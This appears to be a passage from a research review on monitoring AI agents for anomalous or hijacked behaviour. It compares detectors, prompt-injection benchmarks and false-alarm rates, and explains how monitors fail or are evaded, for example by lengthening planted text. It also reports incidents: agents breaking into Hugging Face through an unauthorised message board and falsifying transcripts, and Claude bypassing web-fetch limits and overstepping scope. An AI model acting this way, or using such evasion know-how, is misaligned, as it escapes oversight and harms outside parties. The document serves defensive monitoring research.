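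In a further test at a technology company, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 runs that the company's own testers had altered. This figure does not count false alerts. TraceAegis can use new data to add relationships between tools but never to remove one, so if the baseline contained an attack, that harmful path would remain permitted.

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) presents Praetor, a detector that comes closer to a transition matrix. It borrows an idea from computer security, where Forrest and colleagues described a program's normal behaviour by the short sequences of requests it makes to the operating system. Praetor records each tool call in normal runs together with up to three calls before it, then blocks any call that never followed the same preceding calls in those records. Suppose a customer-service agent always reads a ticket, writes a summary and then sends an email. If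 an attacker persuades it to send the email straight after reading the ticket, Praetor blocks the email call.

With Praetor, attacks succeeded 2.2% of the time in three structured workflows, compared with 12.8% with a detector that checked each call separately. Praetor caused 2.0% of normal tasks to fail. Checking only the order of calls would have missed 14 of 1,000 artificially assembled attempts to steal data, because those 14 followed permitted paths. Only checks on the contents of the calls stopped them. Dang designed Praetor for agents with a narrow task and few tools, and assumes that someone has verified the baseline.

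### Comparing whole runs

Some detectors describe a run with numbers instead of action labels. The numbers can be embeddings, which are lists that a neural network produces so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) averaged the embeddings of all the steps in a run and applied standard methods for finding outliers. None of these methods reached an F1 score of 0.70. One wrong step among many correct ones barely changed the average, and averaging also discarded the order of the steps.

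Advani then trained a network to match each task with its run. This raised F1 to about 0.82 but still ignored order. The final version, Trajectory Guard, also processes the steps in sequence, compresses them into 128 numbers and tries to reconstruct them. Its training minimises:

Total loss = matching loss + 0.5 × reconstruction loss

The matching loss is high when a task matches another task's run better than its own, and the reconstruction loss is high when the network cannot reproduce the steps. Together they can detect a sensible plan for the wrong task and a badly formed plan for the right one. On a validation set, matching alone scored 0.82, reconstruction alone 0.75 and the combination 0.92.

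Trajectory Guard's F1 scores on two final test sets were 0.88 and 0.94. GPT-5 had created the abnormal runs in both by inserting one to three wrong steps into normal runs, such as closing a music app partway through a task that still needed it. On two outside collections of faulty runs, the detector found 86% and 92% of the faults, but neither collection included normal runs for measuring false alerts. The detector's F1 fell from 0.96 on runs of two to five steps to 0.87 on runs of 11 or more, which Advani attributes to the fixed limit of 128 numbers.

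Skynet addresses the problem of the harmless research run by learning several typical patterns of normal work instead of one. It represents each run as a graph of steps and the links between them, and scores a new run by its distance from the nearest pattern. If the baseline contained enough research, R N N N R N could be close to a research pattern and raise no alert. But an agent that sent private data to an outside server might produce a similar graph, so a wider definition of normal can also let more misconduct go undetected.

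An agent can also fail by leaving something out. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that an omission barely changes the shape of a run, since the remaining steps look ordinary. The detector it studies compares each step with a reference built from successful runs. Such a reference is risky because the agent may have broken a rule to succeed in some of those runs.

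### Learning known faults

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses examples of faults to train a small language model to recognise faulty runs and identify the first wrong step. To make the examples, the researchers took correct runs, inserted an error at a chosen step and had a language model continue from there. They created three kinds of fault: failing the task, taking unnecessary steps, and carrying on when the task was impossible or already complete. They paired each of the 31,742 faulty runs with the correct run it came from.

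TrajAD's F1, averaged over normal and faulty runs, was 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without this training. The difference was larger on a test of locating errors, which required the correct step and a roughly matching description. TrajAD scored 53.8% on this test, and the model without the training scored 5.5%. Locating the error could let an agent return to the point just before its mistake instead of starting again.

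The researchers also trained a version of TrajAD without any tasks in which an agent acts in a physical or simulated environment, then tested it on those tasks. Its F1 was 83.1%, almost as high as the 83.8% of the version trained on all task types, but it located errors less well. The faults belonged to the same three categories as before, so the test shows that TrajAD can recognise familiar faults in a new setting, but not whether it would recognise a new kind of fault.

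Two other systems learn from known faults. The detector in *OpenClawBench* (2026) chooses between "normal" and five types of anomaly, including ignored errors. *AgentGuard* (2026) derives rules for coding agents from failed runs that have been reviewed.

The difference between learning normal behaviour and learning known faults is not always clean:

| Detector | What it learns from | Where faults enter |
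|---|---|---|
| TraceAegis | Normal runs | Testing only |
| Praetor | Verified normal runs | Testing only |
| Skynet | Normal runs and altered copies of them | Known types of anomaly guided the alterations |
| Trajectory Guard | Normal runs | Artificial faults helped to set the threshold |
| TrajAD | Matched normal and faulty runs | Training |

A detector trained on normal behaviour can flag a fault nobody has thought of, but it will also flag new but harmless behaviour, and it cannot identify what went wrong. A detector trained on known faults can give a more useful alert, such as "the agent ignored an error at step 12", but may miss other kinds of fault. The classifier that identified drugs from mouse behaviour had the same limitation with drugs it had not been trained on.

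### How these detectors differ from MoSeq

None of these systems applies MoSeq directly, and neither do the other designs among the eleven that Abbasi and colleagues compare, which include rules, graphs, sequence models and language models that judge an agent's actions. TraceAegis derives recurring pieces of behaviour from data, but it checks only whether a piece has occurred before, not how often. Praetor uses the order of actions, but its units are tool calls that the harness has already separated. Like VAME, Trajectory Guard compresses and reconstructs a sequence, but it scores each run without dividing it into units.

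A direct transfer from ethology would fit a model to unlabelled agent logs. The model would identify recurring episodes, a rule for what happens within each one, and probabilities for what follows it. Vastola and Rajan analyse models of this general kind for animals. The fitted model could score a new agent run by how improbable its entire sequence of actions was.

Researchers could test whether such units are worth the effort by building two detectors from the same normal runs, one using discovered episodes and the other using only tool names. They would set both thresholds to give the same rate of false alerts, then count how many harmful runs each detector caught. The test should include harmful runs with an ordinary sequence of actions, like the edit that removed the permission check. Discovered episodes would help with those only if the model also received the contents of the agent's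 actions.

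## What tests of agent anomaly detectors show

The closest evidence on how a repertoire-based alarm might perform comes from tests of detectors for hijacked agents. An attacker hijacks an agent by planting instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page, so that it works towards the attacker's goal instead of the user's. Abbasi and colleagues tested several such detectors under conditions that most earlier evaluations left out. They built most of them themselves, rebuilt one from a published design, and ran another, AlignmentCheck, with the instructions its developers had released.

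None of these detectors uses units from an ethological method. All except AlignmentCheck learned from examples of attacks, whereas a repertoire describes only normal behaviour. However, one counts how often an agent uses each tool, much like a usage vector, and another uses the order of the tool calls. Repertoires are therefore likely to fail in the same ways.

The detectors learned from AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 artificial runs in five fields, such as banking and coding. The researchers tested them on other runs from AgentDrift and then on AgentDojo, a separate collection of recorded runs:

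| What the detector uses | AUROC on AgentDrift | Precision if 2% of runs are attacked | AUROC on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten summary features, such as run length and repeats | 0.830 | 0.054 | 0.482 |
| The same features and a count of each tool | 0.879 | 0.076 | 0.473 |
| The same features and the order of the tools | 0.936 | 0.238 | 0.513 |
| The full text of every step | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.520 |
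| AlignmentCheck, running on Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 0.073 | 0.930 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The text detector's precision of 1.000 comes from a test with no false alerts among 825 harmless runs, so its true precision could be as low as 0.77.

### Rare attacks and false alerts

In the eleven earlier evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues examined, between 16% and 86% of the test runs contained attacks or other anomalies. The share is probably much smaller when agents do ordinary work. This share is the base rate, and it strongly affects precision, the proportion of alerts that are true:

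Precision = *bR* / [*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*]

Here *b* is the base rate (the share of runs that are attacked), *R* is the recall (the share of attacked runs that the detector flags) and *F* is the false-positive rate (the share of harmless runs that it flags). The detector that counts tools had a recall of 0.771 and a false-positive rate of 0.192. If 2% of runs are attacked, then in every 1,000 runs it flags on average 15.4 of the 20 attacked runs and 188.2 of the 980 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 15.4/203.6, or 0.076, with 12.2 false alerts for every true one.

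The same detector looks very different at other base rates:

| Share of runs attacked | Precision | False alerts for each true one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.31 | 2.2 |
| 2% | 0.076 | 12.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 249 |

AUROC does not change with the base rate, so a detector can score well on it and still produce mostly false alerts. For half of its alerts to be true at a 2% base rate, this detector would need a false-positive rate of about 1.6%, a twelfth of its actual rate, without losing any recall.

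Precision also depends on how closely the harmless runs resemble attacks. AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to distinguish from attacks. The detector flagged 38.7% of these but only 11.8% of the ordinary harmless runs. If 2% of runs were attacks, its precision would be 0.117 with only ordinary harmless runs and 0.039 with only hard negatives. Precision should be closer to 0.039 for a company whose agents often do unusual but legitimate work.

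Real base rates vary widely. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking challenge with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the permitted scope and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs (21%). At that base rate, a detector with the same recall and false-positive rate would have a precision of about 0.52.

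Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a much larger search, covering about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal work. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four cases of unauthorised access to outside systems that the company already knew about, and no others as severe. One incident may span several transcripts, so four in 481 million isn't an exact base rate, but the true rate is clearly far below 2%. If Claude had wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the transcripts it reviewed, people would have had about 9,200 false alerts to check.

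### New tools

Agents often gain new tools that a detector may have no information about. To measure the effect, Abbasi and colleagues hid the names of randomly chosen tools from the detectors during testing and changed nothing else about the runs.

With every tool name visible, the detector that used the order of tools did best and the one that used only summary features did worst. This ranking reversed when fewer than roughly half of the tool calls used known tools. With no known tools, AUROC was 0.674 for the detector that used order, 0.787 for the one that counted tools and 0.830 for the one that used only summary features. The order-based detector's false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%.

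The order-based detector represented every unfamiliar tool with the same placeholder. No training run had contained this placeholder, so the detector tended to flag harmless runs that contained it as attacks. The researchers largely fixed this by replacing a fifth of the tool names with the placeholder during training. The false-positive rate then stayed between 5% and 7%, although AUROC still fell from 0.943 to 0.794 when all the tools were unknown.

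A repertoire whose units are tool names would have the same weakness. If an operator replaced half of an agent's tools, about half of its steps might fit no known unit, and every run would look abnormal. Labels such as "read" and "edit" could still apply, but only if the labeller correctly recognised what each new tool did. Even AlignmentCheck, which uses a language model, relied partly on tool names. Hiding all the names reduced its AUROC on AgentDrift from 0.856 to 0.765.

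### Familiar tasks make tests too easy

Researchers usually split runs at random into training and test sets, so runs of the same task can end up in both. Zavrak found that this can greatly exaggerate a detector's performance. Without the text of the tool calls and responses, a detector's AUROC was 0.640 on new tasks but 0.898 after a random split. With the text, it was 0.891 on new tasks and 0.992 after a random split.

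Different tasks use different tools, so a detector can learn which combinations of tools belong to the attacked tasks in its training data. This works well when the same tasks appear in the test. These figures are averages of only three runs, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

New tasks do not always cause such a drop. When Abbasi and colleagues tested a detector based only on tool counts, its AUROC was 0.777 on familiar tasks and 0.788 on new ones. All the tasks in each field of AgentDrift share one set of tools, so a detector has less to memorise. Any drop therefore depends on how much the new tasks change the agent's behaviour, which an operator cannot learn from a random split.

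### A second benchmark

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo, where their AUROCs ranged from 0.473 to 0.520. The AgentDojo attacks were detectable, since the same types of detector reached 0.741 to 0.996 when trained on other AgentDojo tasks.

Some of the detectors had learned patterns that came from how the datasets were built. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" appeared in 74% of the ordinary harmless training runs but fewer than 5% of the attacked ones, a difference unrelated to hijacking. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed phrases appeared in 99.6% of the successfully attacked runs and in none of the harmless ones. A detector that learned these patterns could score nearly perfectly without learning anything general about how a hijacked agent behaves.

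The simpler detectors relied heavily on another misleading clue, the length of tool results, which were shorter in AgentDrift's attacked runs. An attacker writes part of those results and so can change their length. When the researchers lengthened the planted text, the recall of the detector that counted tools fell from 0.771 to 0.033. They did not check whether the longer attacks would still have fooled an agent.

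The two collections differ in their tools, their tasks, how the attacks were made and what counts as a successful attack. Only seven of AgentDojo's 67 tools also appear in AgentDrift. The test shows that the detectors failed to transfer, but not which of these differences caused the failure. Switching between the collections is also a much larger change than an ordinary software update.

AlignmentCheck did transfer, with an AUROC of 0.930. It uses a language model to judge, from the user's request and the agent's actions so far, whether the latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. It does not use the tool results, which contain the planted instructions. The score may be optimistic because Meta, which developed AlignmentCheck, had already evaluated it on AgentDojo.

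Even this monitor would raise mostly false alerts. Under its released decision rule, it flagged 90.0% of the successfully attacked runs and 17.3% of the harmless ones. If 2% of runs were successfully attacked, its precision (the share of alerts that are correct) would be 0.096. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 in place of Llama 3.3, it flagged only 3.8% of the harmless runs, and precision rose to 0.320. But on AgentDrift, the Claude version flagged 31.3% of harmless runs and had a precision of 0.054.

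AlignmentCheck may have transferred better because it compares each action with the user's request, which a repertoire does not record. The study did not test this explanation.

### The closed-world objection

Researchers who monitor computer networks met similar problems long before anyone monitored AI agents. In 2000, Axelsson described how most alarms are false when attacks are rare. As Abbasi and colleagues note, Sommer and Paxson argued in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) that anomaly-based intrusion detection breaks the closed-world assumption behind most machine learning. Under this assumption, everything a system will have to classify belongs to a category in its training data.

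Network traffic keeps changing for harmless reasons, such as a new application or a busy week, so no baseline can include everything legitimate. This is much less of a problem for a program that recognises handwritten digits, because the set of digits is fixed.

The objection is weaker for an agent with a few tools and a fixed workflow, such as one that reads customer tickets and writes replies, because a baseline can cover most of what it should do. It is much stronger for a coding agent that can write and run programs, since each new program may be an action the agent has never taken.

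### Why a baseline ages

A baseline applies only to the model, harness, tools and tasks it was recorded with. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, quotes OpenAI as finding that models' tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with the harness and instructions used in ChatGPT. A baseline recorded in ChatGPT would therefore be a poor guide to how often the same model might misbehave in a test without that harness and those instructions.

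New tasks can change how often an agent uses familiar units, and a new model may do the same work in fewer steps or check its work more often. Subtracting average task and harness effects, as in A-B-D, requires many runs, so it is impossible for a harness that has just gone into use.

An outdated detector can miss misconduct as well as raise false alerts. Suppose an agent's earlier version had to export customer records, but the new version should never do so. TraceAegis, from Liu and colleagues, keeps every path it has learned, so its order check would accept an export that should now raise an alert.

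### Keeping a baseline up to date

One solution is to keep a separate baseline for each context. A coding agent would then have a different standard from one that answers customers, even if both use the same model. But three model versions, four sets of tools and five types of task would already require 60 baselines. If each needed 1,000 checked runs to set a threshold that flags 1% of normal behaviour, someone would have to check 60,000 runs. Even then, the threshold in one context could easily flag 0.5% or 1.5% of normal behaviour by chance.

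Refitting the baseline to recent runs requires less planning, but it can gradually make misconduct look normal. Suppose an unauthorised action follows a common step 0.1% of the time, so its surprise is 6.9 nats. If that rate slowly rises to 5% while the operator keeps refitting, the surprise falls to 3.0 nats, and the alert gets weaker as the problem grows. Keeping an older, checked baseline alongside the new one would show the increase.

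Resetting only the alert threshold takes even less work. Abbasi and colleagues tried this on fields whose runs and tools they had left out of training. The detector that counted tools initially flagged 50% to 72% of the harmless runs in these fields. They then used 200 unlabelled runs from each field to choose a threshold that restored the detector's original alert rate, which reduced false positives to between 22% and 31%. But with the same method and a 2% base rate, the order-based detector found only 12% to 27% of the attacks. Resetting a threshold can control how many alerts people receive without improving how well the detector ranks runs.

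Comparing many runs at once, as most animal studies do, is more promising. Suppose an action appears in 20 of 1,000 runs before an update and 40 of 1,000 afterwards. If the runs are independent, the difference is about 2.6 times what chance would typically produce, so it deserves investigation. No single run would reveal the increase, because the action also occurred before the update. The comparison works only if the tasks and labelling stayed the same, and it cannot show whether the update caused harm.

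### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

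The investigators sorted the messages into categories and plotted how often each occurred every hour. Early on, agents mostly asked questions and requested help. Later, they shared more information and ideas, often about cheating. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the messages and files concerned Hugging Face. The result resembles a repertoire for the whole group, although the investigators built it when they already knew what had happened. They also relied on AI models to analyse the data, and they describe those models as often unreliable.

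A repertoire recorded beforehand might have revealed the change in two ways. The agents were exchanging messages through a service meant for installing software, which could have appeared as a new unit or a rare transition. Agents with different tasks also began working on the same project at about the same time. Comparing the whole group from one day to the next would probably have shown this more clearly than scoring each run separately. Both points are inferences, since nobody has reported testing such a detector on these records.

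There are also reasons to expect such a detector to fail. The agents' assigned work was to break into software, so many steps that would be alarming elsewhere were normal. The baseline might also have contained the misconduct. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents first used an improvised message board during training in May, so a baseline recorded in June without careful checking could have included its use as normal behaviour.

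METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, making some tool calls appear different from what had really happened. All the falsification it found was small in scale, but it could not rule out cases that were harder to spot. A repertoire built from altered transcripts would misrepresent what the agents did, so a detector also needs records that agents cannot change.

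It is also doubtful that another alert would have been enough. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, nearly two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Staff traced it to the hacking test and to agents using an improvised message board, but the on-call team advised that the test did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, staff took the affected service offline, and testing resumed on 7 July with new restrictions. By 8 July, the agents had created a new message board. An alert on 19 July led to the investigation that connected the agents to the attack.

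Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI both missed warning signs and failed to act on them. A group-level comparison might have shortened the gap between 8 and 19 July. In June, however, the company already had an alert and a largely correct explanation for it, but did not stop the test. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI now plans to alert staff within 30 minutes and to pause work automatically if a problem remains unresolved.

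### Unintended actions by Claude

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes much less dramatic misconduct. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites when it should not have, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic reports minimal real-world impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

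A repertoire might have caught Claude's use of link-shortening services, if its labels recorded the type of website and Claude rarely used such services in normal work. It would probably have missed the sensitive forms, because web agents routinely fill in forms and the problem was that Claude should not have submitted these particular ones. An agent that reaches restricted data may also make the same kind of web request as one that reads a public page. Adding the destination, contents and permissions to each label would help, but much of the detector's work would then be checking those details instead of recognising patterns of behaviour.

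These judgements are again inferences. The company gives few details about each case, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in the affected systems, and does not publish the full sequences of actions.

### Alarms, reviews and version changes

A detector that often raises false alarms can still help people decide which runs to read. In 1,000 runs, 20 of which contain attacks, the order-based detector would flag about 58, including 14 of the attacked ones. Reading 58 runs chosen at random would uncover about one attack on average. If people respond to alerts by reading the logs, 44 false alerts may be acceptable for the sake of finding 14 attacks. But if each alert automatically stops the agent, the detector would interrupt 44 harmless tasks.

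Automatic blocking makes more sense for specific actions that an agent should almost never take. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or probe it aggressively, and for unexpected internet access. It blocks a flagged attempt before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

Repertoires may be most useful for tracking changes between versions of a model. The operator can give both versions the same tasks, tools and instructions, then compare hundreds of runs from each. OpenAI did something similar when it reviewed a training run that had contributed to the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Its monitors showed that attempts to probe the computing environment and unauthorised communication between agents both became more common during training. OpenAI had improved these monitors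 using what it learned from the incident, so it might not have noticed the increases at the time. But tracking how often such actions occur could give developers a reason to investigate a model before giving it harder tasks or more access.

When people read only the runs a detector scores highly, they can miss its mistakes among the low-scoring ones. Reviewers therefore also need to read a random sample of the runs it did not flag and check that it covered all the runs it should have. For example, Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. The search had missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access, and that set contained a fourth incident. The company found the set only while collecting material to share with METR.
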